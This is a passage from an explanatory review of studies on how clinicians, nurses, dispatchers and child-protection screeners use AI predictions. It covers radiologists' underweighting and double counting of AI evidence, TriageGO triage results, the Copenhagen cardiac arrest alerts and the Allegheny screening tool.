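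To judge the readings, the researchers needed a correct answer for each patient. Many of these findings have no definitive test apart from imaging, and hospitals mostly run the tests that do exist on patients whose X-rays look suspicious. To avoid this selective labels problem, the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York to read every case with the patient's history. They counted a finding as present if the average of the five radiologists' probabilities was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with a panel of experts, who could be wrong.

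### No average gain, but large effects in both directions

By this standard, the AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the participants. Optimally combining its predictions with a radiologist's own estimates would have raised the AUC to 0.88.

The 78% figure depends on treating the panel's judgement as the correct answer. When the researchers used the consensus of the other participants instead, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of them. That standard may favour habits the participants share, but the result still weakens the claim that the AI is better than most radiologists. The researchers also found no average benefit from AI under the alternative standards.

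Clinical history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the panel's verdict, or about one percentage point on an average gap of 22. The AI predictions brought their probabilities 18% closer to the AI's but no closer to the panel's verdict, and made the radiologists about 4% slower.

This average of roughly zero combines gains and losses. Radiologists read more accurately with the AI's help when it gave a finding a very low probability, but less accurately when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. The help also improved the accuracy of radiologists who were uncertain without AI, and reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that the finding was absent.

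Distrust does not seem to explain this. Only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate, and all of them had seen its output for 50 example patients before starting. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

Results also varied by radiologist, and 48% of them did better with AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for traits that predict who benefits, using all 227 radiologists and 15 findings. Accuracy over this longer list was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Both figures are high because most patients have few of the 15 findings. Less accurate radiologists gained more, as did those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained an extra half a percentage point, which is as large as the average gain.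 The link with calibration is fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured calibration with a ten-band expected calibration error (ECE).

### Giving the AI too little weight

To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared what radiologists did with what they would have done if they had followed the laws of probability. The comparison is easiest to make in odds, which are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 80% is odds of 4.

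The evidence in an AI score is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the AI gives that score to patients with the finding than to patients without it. Someone who updates correctly multiplies the odds from their own reading by this ratio. The model allows people to give either source the wrong weight:

reported odds = (own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio of the AI's score)^b

or, taking logarithms,

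log(reported odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio).

If radiologists update correctly, b and d are both 1. In automation bias, b is larger than d, and in automation neglect, b is smaller than d. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave their own reading nearly full weight and the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 20% probability, and the AI gives a score that is 16 times more common in patients who have the finding than in patients who don't. If the two opinions rest on separate evidence, the odds should rise from 0.25 to 4, a probability of 80%. With the estimated weights, the AI's evidence only roughly doubles the odds, and the radiologist reports about 38%.

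Neglect of this kind wastes information, but on its own it can't make decisions worse. If d is 1, the radiologist moves in the right direction and stops too soon, but still ends up closer to the right answer than before. Since the AI did make some readings worse, the radiologists must also have made another mistake.

### Counting the same shadow twice

The second error in the model is to count shared evidence twice. A radiologist and an AI reading the same image will often respond to the same features, so part of the AI's evidence is already in the radiologist's own estimate. The likelihood ratio should therefore come from patients who look alike to the radiologist, not from all patients. Agarwal and colleagues call this error "signal dependence neglect".

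Suppose, for example, that 150 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. A faint shadow is visible in 300 of the 1,000, including 120 of those with pneumonia, so a radiologist who sees the shadow correctly estimates a 40% chance of pneumonia. The AI's score reflects both the shadow and fine detail that the radiologist can't see. It scores half of these patients at 60% and the other half at 20%. Both scores are well calibrated, since 90 of the first 150 patients have pneumonia and 30 of the second 150 do. The other 700 patients have no shadow, and the AI scores them all at about 4%.

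Now suppose the radiologist has seen the shadow and the AI gives 20%. The right answer is 20%, because the AI has already taken account of everything the radiologist saw. But a radiologist who treats the score as a separate opinion will compare it with the base rate of 15%. Of the 1,000 patients, 30 of the 150 with pneumonia (20%) and 120 of the 850 without it (14%) get a score of 20%. The likelihood ratio is 1.4, so the score looks like mild evidence for pneumonia, and the radiologist raises the estimate from 40% to 49% when it should have gone down to 20%.

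Among the 300 patients with a shadow, the same score goes to 30 of the 120 with pneumonia (25%) and 120 of the 180 without it (67%). The correct ratio is therefore 0.375, which is evidence against pneumonia.

| AI's score | Radiologist without AI | Correct answer with AI | With double counting | With double counting and the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 85% | 55% |
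| 20% | 40% | 20% | 49% | 43% |

The last column combines both errors, using the weights estimated in the experiment. When the AI gives 60%, underweighting the AI's prediction happens to offset most of the double counting, and the radiologist ends up much closer to the truth than without AI. When the AI gives 20%, the radiologist ends up slightly further from the truth than without AI, even though the AI is accurate and perfectly calibrated.

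The radiologists in the experiment behaved much like this. On average, they raised their estimates when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, although correct updating would have lowered them. Of the models the researchers fitted, only the one with double counting reproduces this rise, and it also fits the data best overall.

The researchers then sorted the readings by how double counting should affect them. In 25% of readings, it would still move the radiologist in the right direction and not too far, and AI help brought these readings 9.5 percentage points closer to the panel. In 22%, it would move the radiologist in the wrong direction, and AI help moved these readings 4.2 points further from the panel. In the remaining 52%, the direction would be right but the step might be too large, and AI help moved these readings 3.2 points further away. Weighted by each group's share of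 the readings, the gains and losses nearly cancel.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, which doesn't fit the alternative explanation that they fear liability and only revise probabilities upwards. Agarwal and colleagues leave open the harder question of whether the radiologists combined the evidence badly or misunderstood what the AI's number meant. They also did not preregister the model.

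### Who should read which X-ray

If showing people the AI's prediction doesn't help on average, a hospital might use the prediction to decide who reads the case. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best policy for each AI score, choosing between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The policy minimises

(cost of a missed finding) × (expected errors) + (cost of the radiologist's time).

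A reading costs about $10. False alarms count half as much as misses, because that is the ratio the participants' own treatment decisions implied.

When the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help, and it cost nothing. Radiologists did better without seeing its prediction when that prediction was uncertain. Having radiologists work with the AI was therefore seldom the best choice. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs much more, radiologists should decide about half the cases, most of them without AI.

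The answer changes if radiologists update correctly. More evidence can't make someone do worse if they weigh it all properly, so an assisted radiologist would always be at least as accurate as the AI or an unassisted radiologist. The only reason to leave a case to the AI would be to save the $10. If a miss costs $10,000, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist would never change its decision on those cases.

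Like CoDoC, this policy gives cases with mid-range scores to clinicians working without AI, and it assumes that a different mix of cases won't affect their accuracy. It also treats each finding separately, but a radiologist looks for everything on an X-ray at once, so letting the AI rule out one finding saves little time unless that finding is the reason for the X-ray.

Another option is to change the AI. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker model can help a team more if it is trained on information the person doesn't already have. In the shadow example, a model that used only blood tests might be less accurate than one that used the image, but the radiologist could safely treat its score as separate evidence.

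### Confident predictions and human effort

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested policies of this kind on new participants in an online fact-checking experiment. Members of the public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers had calibrated its probabilities.

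In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. They reasonably spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a 100% probability that it was true than when it gave 50%. But many participants then disagreed with the AI anyway. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed the AI. Between those values, they did better than the AI. At 50%, where the AI's answer was no better than a guess, they were right 62% of the time.

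The second stage compared five policies, including the one that the first stage suggested would work best. The table also shows the AI alone.

| Policy | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% |
| People see one of only three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its help | 74.7% |
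| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than having either decide them all. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements left to them added 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. When people decided every statement, the AI's advice improved their results by 3.5 points, and showing its probability as one of three coarse levels worked as well as showing an exact percentage.

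Reduced effort was a minor problem. Judging by what people could work out for themselves, it lowered accuracy by 2.7 points when the AI gave a probability below 25% and hardly at all otherwise. Overconfidence mattered more. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting people's confidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would add only 0.1.

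The radiologists made the opposite mistake. They gave their own readings about the right weight but gave the AI's predictions far too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. If so, a hospital and a volunteer fact-checking service would need to train their people differently, though two experiments with such different tasks can't establish this.

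Both experiments used models that are now old, so the fact-checking researchers estimated what would happen if people reacted to the probabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, as they had to GPT-4o's. With web search, Sol alone gets 86.4% of the statements right. Letting people make every decision with its advice would lower that to 83.0%, and the best division of labour would raise it only to 86.7%. Under that division, people would still decide 14% of the statements, but they would be barely better than Sol on most of them.

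### Learning what a confidence figure means

People may get better at using a tool's confidence figures with practice. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people watch an animation of coloured dots, see an AI's answer about which colour had more dots, and judge whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. After each of 50 trials, participants learned whether they had judged correctly.

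The AI was right half the time in every group, but the meaning of its confidence varied.

| AI's stated confidence | Correct in trials 1–10 | Correct in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for over- and underconfidence almost completely within a few minutes. Li and Steyvers describe what they learned with a formula much like Platt scaling:

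log(believed odds that the AI is right) = t + w × log(odds stated by the AI).

Here t is general trust in the AI, and w is sensitivity to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the surprise, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the probability the person had given to the AI being right. With typical starting values, a person believes that an AI stating 90% confidence has an 89% chance of being right. If the AI is then wrong, the learning rates estimated for the overconfident AI imply that this belief drops to about 82%. This large drop helps people learn that the AI is overconfident.

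Reversed confidence was much harder to learn to use. By the end, 44% of people in that group had not learned to use it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Most of those who failed came to ignore the confidence figure.

These results help explain why better calibration doesn't reliably improve people's decisions, since users can learn to correct a consistent bias themselves. But the participants had no evidence of their own to double count, and they found out the answer immediately, whereas a radiologist may wait months for an outcome or never hear of it.

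Radiologists change how they treat a tool over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 of them over more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They might have learned that the AI was usually right, or they might have stopped checking as carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but mortality is too crude a measure to show which explanation is right.

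In cases where radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, neither radiologists nor the AI found a clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been false alarms, although a clot can also clear with treatment.

### How typical is the result?

The broadest check is the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 370 results from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The radiologists working with AI also fell short of the better of the two, but unlike people in these experiments on average, they did no better with AI than without it.

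When people were better than the AI, the two together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of it. People still gained most from working with a stronger AI, improving by 0.74 standard deviations over working alone, but they lost part of its advantage by overruling it when it was right. A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge can therefore have good reason to buy the more accurate model, even if the doctor and model together do worse than the model alone.

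The kind of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, as in triage and diagnosis. They gained 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image, though this gain could be due to chance. Neither displaying the AI's confidence nor explaining its answers made a significant difference.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. The meta-analysis therefore provides much evidence about advice but very little about the kind of routing that worked best for fact-checking and that MASAI used for mammograms.

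In a trial with 50 American physicians, as with the radiologists, an AI that outperformed its users barely helped them. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to a large language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning on written cases, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians.

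### Would feedback help?

The experiments in the meta-analysis gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) recorded how each of the 74 papers ran its experiments. Participants typically did one session of about 30 trials, had no practice, and were not told whether they were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback on outcomes.

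With feedback, people and AI together did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, and without it they did 0.17 worse, though the ranges around both figures include zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers.

| AI explains its answers | Number of results | Combination compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 (−0.18 to +0.48) |
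| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps only people who can find out when it is wrong. This is plausible, since a fluent explanation of a mistake may otherwise make the mistake more convincing. But researchers did not assign feedback at random in any of the 74 papers, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible. Participants in the fact-checking experiment also trusted themselves too much, even though they saw the correct answer after every statement.

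Giving radiologists feedback is also harder than giving it to people who count dots. But a hospital could have its radiologists practise on past cases with a known diagnosis, showing them the AI's prediction and then the diagnosis. This could teach them about double counting only if, in some of the cases, the AI and the radiologist reacted to the same misleading feature.

### Combining opinions by formula

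Software can also combine the doctor's and the AI's opinions, so that nobody has to weigh the AI's prediction. Each gives a diagnosis without seeing the other's, and a fixed rule merges them. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using more than 2,100 written cases with known diagnoses.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarises results from over 40,000 diagnoses by medical professionals and five language models. Groups of AI models alone did better than 85% of the individual professionals. Mixed groups did better still, and adding even one model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, improved the result. This was because people and models tended to get different cases wrong, and a person often knew the answer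 when the models failed.

Combining people's estimates with the AI's in a formula helps more when their errors differ more. In the radiology experiment, the best statistical combination raised the AUC from the AI's 0.85 to 0.88. In the fact-checking experiment, a formula that used the AI's probability and people's final estimates reached 75.3%. This was only slightly more than the 74.9% reached by dividing the statements between people and the AI, which needed people for fewer than half of them.

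The diagnosis study used short written cases rather than patients, and its groups were simulated. Pooling also saves no labour, because a doctor has to make a complete diagnosis before the software can combine it with the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky warn that people may start to exaggerate their answers if they know a formula will average them with a machine's.

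## Emergency departments: recommending a triage level to a nurse

A triage nurse has a few minutes with each new patient, whereas the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment could take their time over an X-ray. The nurse must decide how long the patient can safely wait, usually before any test results are back. TriageGO, a tool developed from research at Johns Hopkins University, recommends a triage level while the nurse is still at the computer.

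### Why the middle level fills up

Most American emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The Emergency Nurses Association (ENA), which publishes the ESI handbook, says about 94% of US hospitals use the index.

Training slides from TTUHSC, a health sciences university in Texas, set out the steps for assigning a triage level. A patient who needs immediate life-saving treatment goes to level 1, and one in a high-risk situation goes to level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many "resources" the visit will take. These include blood or urine tests, X-rays, scans, intravenous fluids, injected drugs, specialist opinions and procedures such as stitching a wound, according to FPnotebook, a medical reference site. Very abnormal vital signs can still move a patient to a more urgent level.

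The table adds figures from nearly 1.8 million visits to six New York hospitals, reported in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025).

| Level | Criterion | Share of visits | Admitted to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs life-saving treatment now | 0.8% | 64.8% |
| 2 | High risk | 20.5% | 38.6% |
| 3 | Stable, two or more resources | 55.5% | 16.0% |
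| 4 | Stable, one resource | 20.6% | 1.9% |
| 5 | Stable, no resources | 2.7% | 0.5% |

A blood test and an X-ray are enough to count as two resources, whether the patient soon goes home or ends up in intensive care. Half of all admissions came from level 3, and the admission rate there was close to the 17.5% for patients overall, so knowing that a patient is at level 3 barely helps predict whether they will be admitted.

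The triage level determines what happens to a patient next. Patients at levels 1 and 2 see a doctor quickly, those at level 3 wait, and those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a "fast track" for minor problems.

Nurses using the scale also miss many of the sickest patients. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals. They estimated that nurses assigned the wrong level to a third of patients and that the scale had a sensitivity of 66% for critical illness.

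### How TriageGO arrives at a level

Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how the tool works. It takes only what a nurse normally collects on arrival: age, sex, how the patient got there, five vital signs, the main complaint and current medical problems. From these it estimates the probability of three outcomes:

- critical care, meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care
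- emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department
- admission to hospital.

Each hospital has its own version of the model. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission determines whether it recommends 3, 4 or 5.

The recommendation appears within seconds, with a short explanation in plain language. Software writes the explanation from Shapley values, which measure how much each input contributed to the prediction. The nurse can accept the level or assign a different one.

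This procedure changes the meaning of the lower levels. Under the ESI, a healthy 25-year-old who needs a blood test and an ultrasound belongs at level 3, but TriageGO can recommend level 4 if that patient is almost certain to go home. A shift of patients from level 3 to levels 4 and 5 therefore results partly from the tool's design and doesn't by itself show that triage has become more accurate.

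Earlier evidence suggested that level 3 patients can be separated by risk. *Artificial intelligence assisted acute patient journey* summarises a 2018 study that tested the tool's predecessor on 172,726 past visits, 65% of them at level 3. Patients whom the model would have moved up to level 1 or 2 had almost five times the risk of a critical outcome.

### Three departments, before and after

Taylor and colleagues published the main evaluation of TriageGO in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They studied 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States, comparing the 180 days before each department adopted the tool with the 180 days after. Levin and colleagues, who reuse the data, give the counts at each triage level.

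| Level assigned by the nurse | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |

*What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article that quotes the paper at length, reports that nurses also gave a high initial triage level to a larger share of the patients who later died in hospital or went to intensive care. This is the most impressive result, because they gave high levels to a smaller share of patients overall.

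The median stay in the departments fell from 311 minutes to 292, and Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences. The largest reductions were for the critically ill, who reached critical care more than two hours sooner. That seems a large effect for a triage level, which mostly affects the beginning of a visit. Part of the reduction may have come from beds becoming free elsewhere in the hospital.

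### What else could have changed

A before-and-after study has no group that went without the tool over the same period, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal trends could distort the comparison. The first department started using the tool in May 2021 and the last in April 2023, so at both, the "before" period included winter and the "after" period included summer. The first of those winters also fell during the pandemic, when people with minor problems may have stayed away.

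Visits also rose, by about 7,800. If all the extra patients had minor problems, the share at levels 4 and 5 would have risen from 23.9% to about 30% with no change in how nurses did triage. The actual share was 35.4%, so extra minor cases could explain more than half of the shift, but not all of it. They would also shorten the median stay.

Levin and colleagues argue that the faster flow made room for the additional patients, but under their own model it probably accounts for only some of them. They assume that in a crowded department, stays that are 5% shorter allow about 5% more visits. These departments handled 9.6% more, so something besides the tool was probably changing.

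The improvement in sensitivity is harder to attribute to other causes, because sensitivity is calculated only from patients who turned out to be critically ill. A summer influx of patients with sprained ankles would not affect it. But the kinds of critical illness may have differed between the two periods, and staff may have taken more care over triage because the new system drew attention to it. The staggered start helps a little, since no single event could have coincided with the launch at all three sites. Starting the departments in random order and using the later ones as a comparison group would have helped more.

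Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the result. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) lists Beckman Coulter Diagnostics as an affiliation of Hinson, Levin and Steinhart, who worked on the evaluation. The company sells TriageGO and belongs to Danaher, where Levin now works. Levin and colleagues' economic analysis estimates that the three departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most of their costs are fixed, or by $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. Both estimates count all the additional visits, and the researchers accept that any remaining confounding would affect these estimates too.

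### Nurses who agreed with the tool

Nurses recorded whether they agreed with each recommendation, so Taylor and colleagues could compare those who usually agreed with those who often didn't. *What if AI ran ER triage?* reports that the nurses who usually agreed generally did better than the model alone, and that those who often disagreed always did worse than the model.

Taylor and colleagues caution that the high-agreement nurses may simply have been more skilled, so the finding doesn't establish that following the tool makes nurses better. The same pattern could appear even if nurses ignored the tool. If there are only two triage levels, the tool is right for 80% of patients, and nurses' mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, a nurse who is right 90% of the time will agree with it on 74% of patients (72% where both are right and 2% where both are wrong). A nurse who is right 60% of the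 time will agree with it on only 56%. As in the study, the nurse who agrees more often is more accurate than the tool and the other is less accurate, although neither was influenced by it.

A hospital could separate nurses' own judgment from the tool's influence by having them enter a triage level before the recommendation appears, at least for a sample of patients. It could then measure how often the tool changed a nurse's mind and whether those changes were improvements. This would take a few more seconds per patient and might irritate some nurses.

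In this comparison, complementarity depended on the nurse. Some nurses using the tool assigned better triage levels than the model would have alone, but others would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

### Adding the nurse's opinion to the model's

In September and October 2024, Nover and colleagues asked 574 triage nurses at the six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York to predict, yes or no, whether each patient would be admitted. The researchers compared 46,912 answers with the predictions of a model trained on earlier visits.

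| | Correct | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | 85.7% |
| Model, threshold 30% | 85.4% | 70.8% | 88.9% |
| Model, threshold 50% | 86.7% | 45.3% | 96.7% |
| Model at 50% and nurses, by vote | 86.2% | not reported | not reported |

The share of correct predictions is a poor measure here, since predicting that nobody would be admitted would have been right 81% of the time. The fairest comparison is between the nurses and the model at a 30% threshold, where it predicted about as many admissions as they did. At that threshold, the model correctly identified roughly 540 more admissions than the nurses and produced about 1,200 fewer false alarms.

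Adding the nurses' votes lowered accuracy by half a point compared with the model alone. Nover and colleagues conclude that the nurses' predictions added nothing, but they had little chance to add anything in this test, because the model's inputs already included the ESI level and the triage notes, both of which came from a nurse. Much of what the nurses knew was therefore in the model's prediction before they voted. The same kind of overlap between two opinions led radiologists to count evidence twice.

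Voting also ignores confidence. A model probability of 51% counts the same as 99%, and a nurse who is certain counts the same as one who is guessing. Nover and colleagues mention an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues in which nurses did worse than a simple scoring tool overall but better when they were confident. Cameron and colleagues suggested using the tool by default and letting a nurse overrule it when certain. The Mount Sinai nurses could answer only yes or no, so we can't tell from their data whether this would have worked.

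None of the nurses saw the model's output, and nobody used it to reserve beds. The study only compares forecasts, so it doesn't show how a nurse would respond to advice.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

An older randomised trial did test how people respond, under much greater time pressure. When someone calls an ambulance for a person whose heart has stopped, the dispatcher must recognise the cardiac arrest from the caller's description and start explaining how to do chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second.

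Whenever the probability crossed a threshold, the software randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. It did this on 5,242 calls between September 2018 and December 2019. After exclusions, mostly of false alerts, 654 confirmed cardiac arrests remained.

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 93.1% | 90.5% |
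| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Over all the calls it processed, the model had a sensitivity of 85.0%, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers, so Blomberg and colleagues concluded that using a more sensitive model had not improved the dispatchers' sensitivity.

The trial had little chance of showing that the alerts helped. It included only calls on which the model raised an alert, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those arrests unaided, so the alerts could have added at most 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had planned the size of the trial around a difference of 10 points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the actual difference runs from about −2 to +7 points, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible.

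Dispatchers also had good reason to be sceptical, because fewer than one alert in five was correct. Many of the false alerts concerned patients who were getting the full emergency response anyway, but following every alert would still have meant 1,519 unnecessary full responses to recognise 54 more arrests, or about 28 for each arrest. When the model raised an alert and the dispatcher disagreed, the dispatcher was right about 97% of the time.

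Even so, ignoring the alerts may have been a mistake. At the 19-to-1 weighting used in earlier examples, 28 false alarms per case is too many, but most people would consider a missed cardiac arrest far more than 19 times as bad as an unnecessary ambulance trip. The additional responses would have increased urgent ambulance dispatches by only 2.7%. A dispatcher can't make that calculation during a call, so the service has to make it beforehand and tell staff what to do. Copenhagen told dispatchers to send an ambulance and a doctor at once if they acted on an alert, but let them ignore it. Blomberg and colleagues say that, in hindsight, they should have provided more training.

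### Timing, trust and effort

The Copenhagen alerts appeared an average of only 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the cardiac arrest. When the software suppressed the alert, dispatchers took 22 seconds from the moment it would have appeared. Even with an alert, they seem to have continued with their own questions and reached the answer at their own pace.

TriageGO's advice comes at a more convenient point than the Copenhagen alert did. The nurse has entered the data, has to choose a level anyway, and can accept the recommendation without extra work. The nurse can also check TriageGO's explanation against the patient. The Copenhagen alert came without an explanation, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, and it competed for attention with a frightened caller. But because TriageGO's advice arrives early and is easy to accept, a busy nurse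 may stop forming an independent opinion.

PRAIM's mammography software, by contrast, showed a warning only after the radiologist had dismissed an exam. At least 9% of those warnings correctly pointed to a cancer, while about 3% of the Copenhagen alerts that dispatchers disagreed with were correct. The radiologist could also look at the marked region again, whereas a dispatcher can't replay the call while the caller is waiting.

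The effort of opening a tool can limit its use even when its advice is good. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a tool built on several language models. Emergency doctors had to open it themselves, and use fell from 68% to 30% over four weeks, although reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate. With each additional hour on shift, the odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opens it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for only about 10% after eight hours.

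Yesil attributes the fall in use to fatigue. That is plausible, but departments may also get busier as a shift goes on, and doctors may learn which patients the tool is useful for. The odds of doctors using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Length of stay was 4.9 hours both in the unit with the tool and in a parallel unit without it. Because use fell so far, this is weak evidence of what the tool could do for a department that used it consistently.

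A recommendation that appears automatically, like TriageGO's, avoids this decline because nobody has to remember to open it. Nurses could still stop reading it, however, and as with the radiologists' clot-detection software, a falling rate of disagreement would not reveal that.

### Much about accuracy, little about patients

Ashour's October 2026 review shows how rarely researchers study any of this. Ashour searched 16 years of research on AI and remote triage and included 27 studies. The 13 studies in the quantitative analysis mainly concerned how well models predict outcomes. Four of them compared a model directly with conventional triage, and the model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher. Many of the prediction studies had not reported calibration properly or tested the model at another hospital.

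The other 14 studies were too varied to pool. Some found that remote triage by phone or video shortened the wait for a first assessment by 15% to 40%, and that fewer people left without seeing anyone. These benefits come from changing how patients reach a clinician, not from a model's score. The review's figures on cost and fairness are projections.

Most studies of tools in use have not measured effects on patients' health either. Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so they could not tell whether anyone sent to the fast track became seriously ill at home. Blomberg and colleagues recorded whether the patient's heart started beating again, which happened in 31.8% of cases with the alert shown and 28.9% with it suppressed. The study had so few patients that this difference could easily be due to chance.

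## Child-protection referrals: risk scores, overrides and two randomised evaluations

Unlike an emergency department, which eventually sees nearly every patient, a child-protection agency can't visit every reported family, so its staff also have to decide which families not to visit. Several American agencies give staff a risk score to help with this decision, and researchers have tested such scores in randomised trials in Colorado and Pennsylvania.

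### From a phone call to an investigation

A case begins with a referral, which is a report of suspected abuse or neglect, usually made to a telephone hotline. Grimon and Mills (2026) explain in *Better Together* that American agencies receive about four million such calls a year. In the Colorado county they studied, three-quarters come from people such as teachers, police officers and doctors, who are legally required to report any suspicion. Staff then either "screen in" the referral, which means sending an investigator to the family, or "screen it out". Nationally, staff screen in about half. Families whose referrals they screen out often never learn that anyone reported them.

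The investigator visits the home, decides whether the evidence supports the allegation, and may recommend services for the family. In extreme cases, the child goes into foster care.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners and their supervisors make more than 80 screening decisions a day. In the Colorado county, a team of about five social workers meets each weekday morning, reads out the new referrals and discusses each one until everybody agrees.

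Investigating a family that has done nothing wrong can seriously harm it through fear and stigma, and failing to investigate can leave a child in serious danger. Agencies miss many children, although they would also be expected to investigate too much, because missed cases bring bad publicity and political pressure, as Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) point out in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. Grimon and Mills calculate from Californian records that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had been reported before, in a report that nobody investigated.

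### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's Department of Human Services (DHS) names Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology as leader of the team that built it. According to a research summary (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a referred child's removal from home within two years. The developers trained the model on nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, using 800 items of administrative data, such as earlier referrals.

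The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal is a stronger sign of danger, but it is still a decision by officials, and they can only remove children whose families they have investigated (the selective labels problem).

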